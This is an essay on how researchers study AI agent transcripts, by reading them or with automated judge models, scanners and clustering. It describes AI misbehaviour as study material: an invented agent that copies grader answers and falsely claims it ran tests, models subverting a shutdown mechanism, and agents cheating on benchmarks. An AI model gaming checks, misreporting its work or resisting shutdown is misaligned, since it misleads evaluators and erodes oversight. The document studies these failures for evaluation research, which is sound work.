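# Reading AI Outputs Directly or Through Automated Analysis: What Researchers Gain and Lose

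## What researchers read, and what automated analysis does in its place

People who study AI systems learn much of what they know from what those systems write and do. A chatbot produces conversations. An agent, which is a language model that calls tools such as a web browser or a command line in a loop until it finishes a task, leaves a long record of actions and their results. The older way to study these records is direct reading of the raw text. Researchers now also use automated analysis, in which software, usually another language model, summarizes, sorts, searches or scores thousands of records. They disagree about how much of the reading they can hand over to software.

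### Inside a transcript

A transcript, which some researchers call a trace or log, is the full record of one run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results) and outputs (the final submission and its grade). In an invented example, a web shop charges the wrong delivery price for parcels over 20 kilograms, and an agent has to repair the pricing code.

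1. The agent receives the task, a list of tools and a rule that it must not change the tests.
2. In its reasoning it writes a plan: read the pricing file, run the tests, repair the formula.
3. It opens the pricing file and gets forty lines of code back.
4. It tries to run the tests. The result is "command not found", because nobody installed the test program.
5. It tries to install the program, and the network connection fails.
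6. It lists the project's files and finds one with expected prices.
7. It opens that file, which holds the right answer for every parcel in the grader's check.
8. It writes in its reasoning that these look like the grader's answers and that copying them is the quickest way to finish.
9. It replaces the formula with a table of the copied prices.
10. It ends with a message to the user: the heavy-parcel prices are now fixed and tested.

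A grading program then compares the shop's prices with the expected ones, finds that they match and records a pass. The transcript shows three problems that the score leaves out. The shop will misprice any parcel whose weight is not in the copied table, the agent reported a test it never ran, and whoever set up the exercise omitted a program and included the answers.

The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for the record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a related distinction between the transcript and the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Closing messages also leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. A message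 referred to about one action in eleven, and a model given only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Much of what is missing is surely routine detail that few users want. But the share was the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work, so a reader can't tell from how much a message reports whether the work went well.

Ten steps take a minute to read, but real runs are much longer. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined one run in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. It made 554 tool calls, launched helper agents 79 times and generated almost 13 million tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take about four months of full-time work. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*,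 put the upper range of current tests at 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task.

### Why anyone reads them

Most tests of agents report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This is useful, but it doesn't show why an agent failed. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 attempts at 71 security puzzles by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, and about 30% of their messages there amounted to saying the task could not be solved. A refusal is little evidence of whether the agent could have solved the puzzle. Giving up is harder to interpret, since it may reflect a lack of skill or persistence.

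The test itself may also be broken. Mohl and colleagues looked for four kinds of fault: answers the agent can reach, tools that fail, tasks an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about the form of the answer. The web-shop run has both leaked answers, which raise scores, and broken tools, which lower them.

The effect on published scores can be large. In a customer-service test called τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average estimated chance that an agent would pass a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher at the company then noticed, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, the score was 95%, but Anthropic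 had also moved the model to a less restrictive set of tools and prompts, so the broken grading does not account for the whole gain.

### Summarize, group, label, report

One kind of automated analysis starts without a fixed question. A well-documented early example is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot. In Clio, a model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Later tools still broadly follow these steps, but the mechanics have become simpler. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a set-up for the analysis tool Docent in which one model call summarizes each transcript and a further call takes all the summaries at once and groups them. Transluce's *Search and clustering* now recommends that a coding agent also write the analysis plan.

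Suppose 200 agents attempt the web-shop task and an analyst runs all 200 transcripts through such a chain.

The model's summary of the run above might read: "The agent could not run the tests because the test program was missing, consulted a file of reference prices, and corrected the pricing function." Each clause is defensible, but the summary leaves out the admission in step 8, the copied table and the untrue claim of a test. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model may also invent details, misread slang or miss what a writer only implies.

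Clio next converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then assigns each summary to its nearest group. The web-shop run belongs both with the runs that lacked a test program and with the runs that used the answer file, but it can go into only one group. It goes with the first because its summary opens with the missing test program. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly for items that fit no single category and for rare topics.

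A model then titles the group "Test program not installed", and the software counts 31 runs. The title covers what the 31 have in common, so it leaves out anything only some of them did. If three agents copied the answers, they may never form a group of their own. To protect privacy, Clio normally also discards any group with too few users or conversations. Its makers say it isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

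The last step is the report, which might include the line "Missing software was the most common obstacle, affecting 31 of 200 runs." Smaller groups may get a line or nothing. The link back to the evidence can also break at this step. A report by Transluce's *Docent Agent* cites the runs behind each claim, but each step can cite only what it directly received, so a step that works from group titles alone has no transcript to cite. Some evidence suggests that this last compression loses the most information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what gets lost when one agent passes notes to its successor, and most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. That loss went away when the agent wrote each summary from the original record. Handover notes are not research reports, but a report that a model writes from group titles is also a summary of summaries.

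The analyst who reads the report will install the test program and leave the answer file where it is. If the chain treats such runs the same way every time, it has a blind spot, a kind of case it systematically fails to report, and readers can't detect this from the report. But the chain also provides a real gain by showing that 31 of 200 agents hit the same obstacle, which no single transcript could show. A person who read five transcripts might well have taken the obstacle for bad luck.

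### Asking one fixed question

The other kind of automated analysis begins with a question. A scanner is any automated check run over transcripts, from a keyword search to a language model given a question. The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected it is being tested, and calls to tools that don't exist. Some scanners need no language model. For example, a search for "command not found" would catch step 4 in every run where it occurred, with very little compute.

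Keyword searches miss cases when the same behavior can be worded in many ways. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, first looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed clear refusals that used none of these terms. They then built a judge model, a language model that applies a written rubric to a transcript and returns a label or a score. Theirs assigned one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) or persistent refusal.

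If asked "Did the agent open a file containing the answers?" about the web-shop run, a competent judge model would answer yes and cite step 7, which the open-ended chain had reduced to a harmless phrase. It would not mention the missing test program, because the question doesn't cover it. Someone therefore has to know what to ask, and one way to find out is open coding, which means reading examples without fixed categories.

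Even a well-chosen question can leave it unclear whether a behavior was absent or just not labeled. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, a judge model gave each of 580 outputs one main label, and only two were labeled "hypothesising". The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or it may have formed them in passing, within outputs whose main label was something else. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that a missing label is weak evidence that the behavior was absent.

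### Two error rates

Suppose a person carefully reads ten web-shop transcripts and finds that the agent opened the answer file in four. A judge model then labels the same ten.

| | Judge model flags it | Judge model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the answer file (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Agent did not (6) | 1 | 5 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the tool finds, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. A researcher who checks only the flagged transcripts will find the false alarm but not the missed case, which is among the six that the judge model didn't flag, so Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing a sample of unflagged transcripts as well. Both rates are accurate only if the person's own reading was right.

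The effect of an error rate depends on how common the behavior is. In 1,000 transcripts with ten real cases, the same judge model would find seven or eight of the cases and wrongly flag about 165 other transcripts.

### Three uses of the same tool

Whether that result is acceptable depends on how researchers use it. If the tool only points a person to transcripts worth opening, 165 false alarms add some hours of reading, and the two or three missed cases are the serious problem. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for agents that delete databases. Such events are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so the search should above all avoid misses.

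A tool may also count something that a person has already defined. False alarms then distort the count as much as misses do. The judge model above would give a rate of about 17% for answer-copying when the true rate is 1%. Transluce therefore separates searching for new behaviors from measuring a known one, and uses a refined rubric for the measurement.

In other cases, people may read only the tool's report. Clio is designed this way to protect users. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), analysts see only the higher-level groups, although authorized safety staff can review individual accounts. Elsewhere, people do this more for convenience. One sample request for the Docent Agent asks it to find an agent's main failures, accept its own reading plan and deliver a report. Readers can follow links to the runs, but they don't have to. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this can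 result in "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

### Replacing and eroding

People arguing about these tools often conflate two claims. The first is that automation can replace direct reading without loss. Researchers can test this by giving the same transcripts to the tool and to a careful reader and comparing what each finds. The second is that automation erodes the habit and skill of reading, whether or not anyone intends it. Testing this requires observing what people do once they have the tool. Either claim could be true without the other. Users of an excellent tool might become unable to notice when its quality drops, while a mediocre tool might lead them to read the raw text more often than before.

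Direct evidence of erosion is harder to find. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers whose engagement fell as an assistant worked through a task, and interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking. These participants were supervising coding agents, not studying transcripts as researchers. Dubois and colleagues remark that people are often tempted to rush or skip looking at the data manually, which suggests that the habit was fragile anyway.

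Some argue that researchers must read raw outputs themselves, because they cannot otherwise know what their numbers mean. Others argue that models should do most of the reading, because no person can cover the volume. A third group combines the two, arguing that people should read first to decide what matters, models should then apply that decision at scale, and people should check the results.

The views differ on three questions of fact: whether analysis models miss things that a person would catch, whether researchers who use them read less or read worse, and whether a small sample checked by a person can replace wide reading.

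## The case for reading raw outputs yourself

Machine-learning researchers were urging each other to inspect data by hand well before language models could do it for them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that checking data by hand probably has the "highest value-to-prestige ratio of any activity in machine learning", a line the programmer Simon Willison (2025) later quoted. The low prestige may help explain why so many people skip it.

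Andrej Karpathy (2019), in *A recipe for training neural networks*, gave a fuller argument. The first of his recipe's six steps is to inspect the data before writing any neural-network code. Karpathy describes spending hours scanning thousands of examples, and he once found duplicates this way and another time corrupted images and labels. He insists on this step because training "fails silently". Ordinary software with a mistake often stops with an error message, but a misconfigured network usually trains anyway and works a bit worse. A small indexing mistake can even feed the network the answer it is supposed to predict.

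Karpathy was writing about training data, much of it images, rather than transcripts, but evaluations also fail silently. The web-shop agent that copied its answers passed, and nothing in its score indicated a problem.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives similar advice for the start of a project. *How I think about my research process* separates exploration from the later testing of hypotheses. Researchers who are exploring often don't know the right questions yet, so they should try to gain information quickly and notice which anomalies deserve a closer look. Nanda thinks junior researchers get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis. Automated analysis is limited at this stage because a judge model has to be given a question, and researchers often don't have one yet. Nanda's advice also covers quick experiments and plots, so it supports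 staying close to the data more than it supports reading in particular.

In *Tips for empirical alignment research*, Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recommends trying out an idea by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models by hand and revising the prompt after each kind of mistake, before moving on to slower methods such as training. He thinks looking at raw samples is good, but that a researcher who would otherwise have to look at a great many should find an automatic measure to use instead.

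Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, give the most detailed version of this view. In *AI Evals*, they write of the first pass through raw transcripts, "Never skip this or delegate it." They report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. They call their advice sharp opinions, not universal truths, and intend it for teams that build products. The advice now includes using an AI agent after a person has done the first stretch of reading.

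### Where the categories come from

Husain and Shankar borrow their method from qualitative research. It begins with open coding, in which the reader writes down, in plain words, whatever seems wrong in a transcript. They suggest noting only the first failure in each transcript, because it often causes the later ones, and waiting until later to work out why it happened. Readers should also record problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, if a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader should note the missing link even if the agent had no way to get one.

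They advise against writing a detailed rubric beforehand, since reviewers who are busy checking items can overlook anything that isn't on the list.

The next step, axial coding, groups similar notes under named types of failure and counts them. The result is a failure taxonomy. For the web-shop runs, a few invented notes might sort like this:

| Reader's note | Failure type |
|---|---|
| "Tells the user it's tested. The test program was never there." | Untrue report of testing |
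| "Says it checked heavy parcels. I can't find a check." | Untrue report of testing |
| "Found the expected prices and pasted them in." | Copied answers |
| "No network, so it couldn't install anything." | Broken set-up |

The reader continues until new transcripts stop adding types or changing the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. A team can then build a scanner for each type that matters. One scanner would search for untrue reports of testing, which the summarizing chain described earlier left out.

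Husain and Shankar argue against having a language model write the notes and create the groups, and they give two examples. In the first, users keep complaining of "lag", and the model files the complaints under "performance issues" without creating a category for slow responses, so the team never learns that slowness is a recurring complaint. In the second, the model groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as "login issues", although these are a stability problem and a speed problem that need different fixes.

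Both examples are hypothetical, so they show what might go wrong but not how often. The second isn't quite a mistake, since both complaints do concern logging in. Grouping them is bad only for someone who has to assign repairs, and a capable model that knew this could probably keep them apart. People also merge things they should separate, and a reader who stops after a few dozen transcripts will usually have seen no example of a rare failure. The case for human categories therefore depends on how often analysis models blur distinctions that a person would keep. If they never did, a team that already knew what it wanted the categories for could take its taxonomy from a model without losing anything.

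### Results that changed when someone looked

Reading can also show that an experiment didn't measure what its designers thought. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, found that a newer model scored well above an older one on a test involving database queries. The gain looked large enough to report to the company's researchers as a real advance in capability, but Buleandra read the transcripts first. The newer model often added a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a query returns. The clause is normally a harmless precaution, but here it happened to help the model avoid a defect in the harness, the software that runs the test. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared, though Arize, which sells evaluation software, gives no figures. The scores were accurate counts of passes,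 so a closer look at them would not have revealed that the defect explained much of the gain.

Grading faults can also hide a model's ability. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes the jump from 42% to 95% described earlier to two causes. New tools and prompts took Claude Opus 4.5 to 78%, and people checking the answers added the remaining 17 points. The benchmark's designers had run every task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range of variation they saw. When all three results were identical, the grader accepted only that exact value, which is why it rejected answers over a late decimal place. Other tasks had instructions that allowed several valid answers, but the grader accepted only one. The team that maintains the benchmark's public leaderboard read the model's responses on eight such tasks and marked them all correct. It dropped a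 ninth task because the original paper's data was no longer online.

So reading accounts for about a third of the total gain. The team also points out that when it built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and few got far enough to run into these faults. Stronger agents did, partly because they found correct methods the designers hadn't foreseen. By then, the tasks that remained "unsolved" were often the ones with broken grading.

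Anthropic's related rule of thumb is that if a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is probably broken. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, found that a task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checked one particular location. In another test, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than following the instructions.

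The best-documented case in alignment research began when Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some models interfere with a mechanism meant to switch them off. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during these runs. The model appeared to treat finishing its assigned task as the main goal and to misjudge how the shutdown instruction related to it. The team then changed the prompt to make clear that allowing shutdown took priority, and the model stopped resisting.

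The second step mattered more. A model's written reasoning may not be a faithful account of why it acts, so reading it gave the team a hypothesis, and the new prompt tested that hypothesis. This did not settle the matter for every model. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown, which fits DeepMind's account. But the models also obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets. Few people would have predicted this from reading transcripts, and it took a large number of trials to see it.

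These cases show that reading outputs sometimes overturns a result. They can't show how often, because people rarely write up the times they read outputs and found nothing. They also don't compare human readers with automated ones. A judge model that made no errors would have reported the LIMIT clause and the rejected decimals if asked why each attempt passed or failed. Mohl and colleagues built their automated search to look for faults of this general kind. Broken experiments therefore become a weaker reason for people to read outputs themselves as analysis models improve.

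### Standards that form during reading

Even an analysis model that makes no errors can be applying a poor rubric. Husain and Shankar describe a support agent that passes refund requests to a human employee, as company policy requires. A perfect judge model with that policy as its rubric would approve every conversation. Someone who read a few of them might notice that customers found the process infuriating and decide that following the policy was the wrong thing to check.

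The main evidence that this happens in practice comes from an earlier study, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The researchers watched nine practitioners, who all used language models in real products, build automatic checks for a small task. The model under test, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies but not hashtags, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence.

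The participants worked with a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Another model, GPT-4, suggested criteria, which participants could edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, the tool generated several candidate checks, either short programs or prompts for a judge model. Meanwhile, the participant graded individual outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then compared the candidates with those grades, discarded any with a false-alarm rate above 20%, and chose the one with the highest recall from the rest.

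This design assumes that people know what they want and only have to show it. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, but EvalGen didn't allow this until they had finished the round and started another. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

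Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading.

The clearest example is a criterion against hashtags, which all nine participants had. One took it to mean that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all. Another was happy to see Nike listed as long as the "#" was gone. EvalGen gave both the same check, a program that searched for the "#" character. This suited the second participant but not the first, who worked out what the rule should mean only after grading several outputs. Greater accuracy would not have helped, because nobody had written down the intended rule. Shankar and colleagues therefore reject the idea that "a better LLM would do better" at this part of the work. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point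 scale, with a median of 4.

Some findings support automated analysis. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they had in mind, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. A model can evidently supply a good first list of criteria, but reading outputs then changed what those criteria meant to participants and exposed gaps. The two participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful, and one who hadn't done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

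Much of the argument relies on this study, which is small. Each participant had one sitting, with outputs that take seconds to read. Everyone saw raw outputs, with no comparison group, so the study doesn't show whether a good summary, or ten examples that a model had picked, would have shifted their standards just as well. It also doesn't show that the later standards were better than the earlier ones.

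That last gap matters because other evidence suggests that people's standards can change without improving. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who assessed chatbot answers over successive rounds. By the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to give credit for the number of sources rather than for whether the sources were authentic or relevant. They also confused criteria that were meant to be separate. They became more familiar with the criteria but did not clearly become more accurate. A researcher whose standards change after reading fifty transcripts may have learned something or may have got used to the model's mistakes.

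Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people read for longer. Their participants were adapting to the particular outputs they read, so a new model or prompt could start the process again. The researchers note that teachers revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work, and that courts never finish deciding what a legal standard covers. But nobody in the study graded for more than 40 minutes, and most marking schemes do become stable enough to use.

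Later work has mostly built on criteria drift rather than trying to measure it again. *RubricCraft* (2026) holds the judge model fixed and audits the written rubric, on the view that grading errors can start there. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for steering automated scoring. The paper accepts that criteria should come from the outputs but finds that this isn't enough to assign scores. People also have to compare outputs with different scores to see which criteria separate them, then combine those criteria into rules that cover every case. This comparison is tedious by hand, so even a researcher convinced by criteria drift has a use for software soon after the first reading.

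### What a reader knows and can't write down

Husain and Shankar also call it "usually a big mistake" to pay an outside company to label transcripts. They think outsiders label superficially because even a well-defined measure requires judgment about the product and its users. They add that an expert's knowledge "cannot be fully captured in a rubric" and that outsourcing separates the person who sees a failure from the people who could fix it. They say people who keep reading transcripts develop a "nose" for where failures are likely to be. Karpathy similarly claims that someone who knows the training data well will notice when a network's prediction doesn't fit with anything in it.

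A language model that reads outputs for a researcher is in some ways like an outside contractor. It may know the subject better than most contractors do, but if it does all the reading, the researcher never develops an instinct for the outputs, even if the model's report is perfect.

There are two claims here. One is that experts bring unspoken knowledge to the reading. This has some support, since Shankar and colleagues traced part of the mismatch between checks and grades to criteria that participants held but had never put into words. The other is that reading creates such knowledge, and the evidence for this is mostly the testimony of people who read a lot of outputs. Husain and Shankar's exceptions fit the first claim better. They approve of hiring outside specialists, as when the study-aid company AnkiHub brought in fourth-year medical students, who had learned medicine at medical school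 rather than from transcripts, to judge its system's medical content.

Experts can put some of this knowledge into words. For teams whose expert has little time, Husain and Shankar suggest recording the expert thinking aloud while reading a handful of transcripts, and they say a single hour can yield deep insights. The team can then add what the expert says to a judge model's instructions.

How much the remainder matters depends on what the researcher does next. An accurate count is enough for someone who only needs to know how often an agent copies answers, but a feel for the material is more useful for choosing the next experiment or deciding whether to believe a surprising score. One could test this by giving some researchers a set of transcripts and others an accurate report on the same runs, then comparing the experiments each group proposes. Husain and Shankar cite no such comparison.

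## The case for letting models do most of the reading

Karpathy's images and the tweets in Shankar's study each took seconds to look at, so a person could get through a hundred in a sitting. Agent transcripts are much longer. Pilditch and colleagues used their tool, Transect, to examine a 13-million-token run, which was one attempt at one task. At 0.75 words a token and 240 words a minute, a person would need about 680 hours to read it. Helper agents wrote 89% of the text, but reading only the lead agent's part would still take about 75 hours.

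Evaluators usually have many attempts to read, and new models keep arriving. Pilditch and colleagues argue that reviewers' time can't grow in proportion to either. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Introducing Docent* that running 100 tasks ten times each produces millions of tokens, and few people will spend hours reading them in the hope of finding a few broken tasks. Meng and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit lab Transluce, built Docent to do much of this reading.

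In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2025) argues that many product teams rely on people to examine outputs by hand for too long. Each time a team updates a chatbot, someone reads dozens of answers to judge whether it improved. Teams put off automating this because they think it requires 100 or 1,000 test examples and carefully validated measures. Ng suggests starting with as few as five examples and a crude measure, then adjusting the measure until it ranks versions of the system as a skilled human judge would.

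Ng mainly objects to people repeating the same judgment after every update. He calls automated checks a complement to manual evaluation rather than a replacement for it. A later letter, *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, recommends starting with an informal look at one or a handful of transcripts.

### What a hundred transcripts can show

Suppose a behavior occurs in a share p of all transcripts, and a researcher reads n of them at random. Each transcript lacks the behavior with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is therefore

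1 − (1 − p)^n

A researcher who reads 100 transcripts has a 99% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one run out of 20. If the behavior occurs in one run out of 1,000, the chance is under 10%, and the researcher would have to read about 3,000 transcripts to raise it to 95%.

If a researcher reads 100 transcripts and finds no cases of a behavior, it could still plausibly occur in up to 3% of runs, which would be 300 cases in a set of 10,000. This limit comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n after n transcripts with no cases. The exact limit is the rate p at which the chance of finding no cases, (1 − p)^n, equals 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

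Both results assume that the reader picks transcripts at random and recognizes every case. If the reader recognizes only half of the cases, 3/n becomes 6/n.

Even an imperfect scanner can find more cases of a rare behavior than random sampling does for the same amount of reading. Suppose a behavior occurs in one of every 1,000 transcripts, or about ten times in 10,000. A scanner with 50% recall would find about five of these, and with a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 100 harmless transcripts. A person who reads all 105 flagged transcripts would see about five real cases, while someone who reads 100 transcripts picked at random would most likely see none.

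This argument depends heavily on the scanner's errors. With the 17% false-alarm rate of the judge model in the web-shop example, the person would have nearly 1,700 transcripts to open. If the scanner misses every instance of the behavior, running it over more transcripts doesn't help. The argument also matters only for rare behaviors, because something that happens in a fifth of all runs will almost certainly turn up in the first 20 transcripts a person reads.

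Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that makes a poor agent can still be a competent grader, because looking for one specific behavior in a finished transcript is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They are responding to the concern that judge models are the same kind of system as the agents they read, so someone has to evaluate the judges too. They also think grading takes little compute, since the judge processes a transcript only a few times, while the agent has to process its growing history at every step. The claim that grading is easier is plausible for narrow questions, but less obviously true for a question like "what went wrong here?", where the judge may have to understand the task better than the agent did.

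### Refusals in 6,390 attempts

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a full account of its study of security puzzles in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*. Many of the 6,390 transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person would need over two years to read them all.

The team first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They noticed that a model labeled B4 kept refusing, that several others gave up after an initial effort, and that some wrote longer and less coherent messages as a run went on. The team then used software to find out how common these behaviors were.

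Some of the counting needed no language model. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The team concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never tried. According to the full study, the 10% refusal rate and the policy flags mentioned earlier both came from another model, B5.

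A check of message counts also showed that all 6,390 transcripts contained at least two messages from the model. A transcript with fewer would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader. Reading a sample could not have established this for every attempt.

Agents can express giving up in many ways, so the team used GPT-4.1 to detect it. The model read one message at a time and judged whether it contained a given statement, such as that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Giving it whole transcripts produced less reliable results. On ten unsolved tasks, three of the models under study made such statements, or turned to the user for help, in 20–60% of their messages, while the newest model from each of the two developers almost never did.

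Scanning ten failed attempts from each of the nine models cost about £30 per question, or 33 pence a transcript. At that price, scanning all 6,390 transcripts for one question would cost around £2,100, and probably less, because successful attempts are shorter. But the team only spot-checked some positive and negative results, reported no error rates, and says statistical validation would have been better. The judge also never saw the models' hidden reasoning or their tool calls.

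### Faults in the tests themselves

Meng and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 79 puzzles from InterCode, a security test at roughly high-school level, five times each, and it solved 68.6%. They began their analysis with a broader question, asking Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck. Missing software came up often, so they then asked which tools the agent had tried to use but couldn't. After they installed 14 packages and switched on network access, the solve rate rose to 78%. In its short announcement, Transluce credits only the packages, but the full write-up lists both changes, and at least one puzzle required network access.

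The higher score is better evidence than Docent's list of reasons, because fixing the problems it listed would have changed little if Docent had been badly wrong about why the agent got stuck.

GPT-4o still failed 11 puzzles on all five tries. The researchers examined these by hand and found that four were broken. One asked who owned an internet address, but the owner had changed since the answer key was written. Five of the other seven became solvable once the researchers gave the agent a hint or corrected its code.

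They also ran Docent on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful requests. Docent found cases where the agent tried to open files that didn't exist. In one case, the researchers noticed that the error message included the folder name "harmful_tools" and that the agent then refused to plagiarize a short story. When they changed the folder name to "tools" and resumed the run, the agent, which was built on Claude, no longer refused. If this happens often, the test overstates how reluctant agents are to help with harm. Meng and colleagues describe one such case and don't say how many they found. They also say that Docent's summaries often contained false positives, but they didn't measure how often.

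*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used Docent more systematically, to analyze 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. The transcripts covered 48 combinations of a model and a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). GPT-5 judged them using separate written rules for each benchmark, looking for violated instructions, tool errors, obstacles in the environment, self-correction, double-checking and cheating.

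The team lost a quarter of its material when the analysis revealed that one agent had seen some of the test tasks in advance. The agent is part of the official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, and comes with a file of worked examples that included those tasks. The team had already spent about $1,000 on the agent's runs. It threw out their scores, which left 1,634 transcripts for the rest of the analysis.

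In the remaining transcripts, agents violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of their failed attempts on two of the three benchmarks. In eight cases on a web-research test, they found the answers online. The discarded runs were still useful because they showed how agents behaved. In some, agents paid for flights with the wrong credit card, which would be counted in a pass rate the same as any other failure.

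People then read at least 30 flagged transcripts for each of three rules and agreed with the judge on 87%, 94% and 100% of them. These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. Kapoor and colleagues chose precision because finding the judge's misses is much harder in transcripts this long and complicated. That's understandable, but it leaves recall unknown, so their counts could be too low. On one rule they also compared GPT-5 with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The two mostly agreed, which is only mildly reassuring because two models can make the same mistake. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer judges probably do better.

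### Cheating that succeeds a few times in a thousand

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its old transcripts for a rarer behavior, cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who led the 2025 write-up, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and its implementation, in a way that invalidates the measurement.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, an "other" category, and information about the intended solution. Each model reported any cheating with a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases where the average was at least 5. People then checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported.

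In the table below, the shares of transcripts are Hamin and Edelman's, and the last two columns apply the sampling formula to them.

| Benchmark and kind of cheating | Share of transcripts | Chance of seeing a case in 100 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% | 26% | about 1,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified: looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
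| SWE-bench Verified: got past the tests without a real repair | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| CVE-Bench: crashed the server by an unintended route | 4.8% | 99% | about 60 |

Someone reading 100 random transcripts from each benchmark would probably miss the first three. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also warns that spot-checking may not catch behavior this infrequent. The same reader would almost certainly see the fourth. In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader gave it credit.

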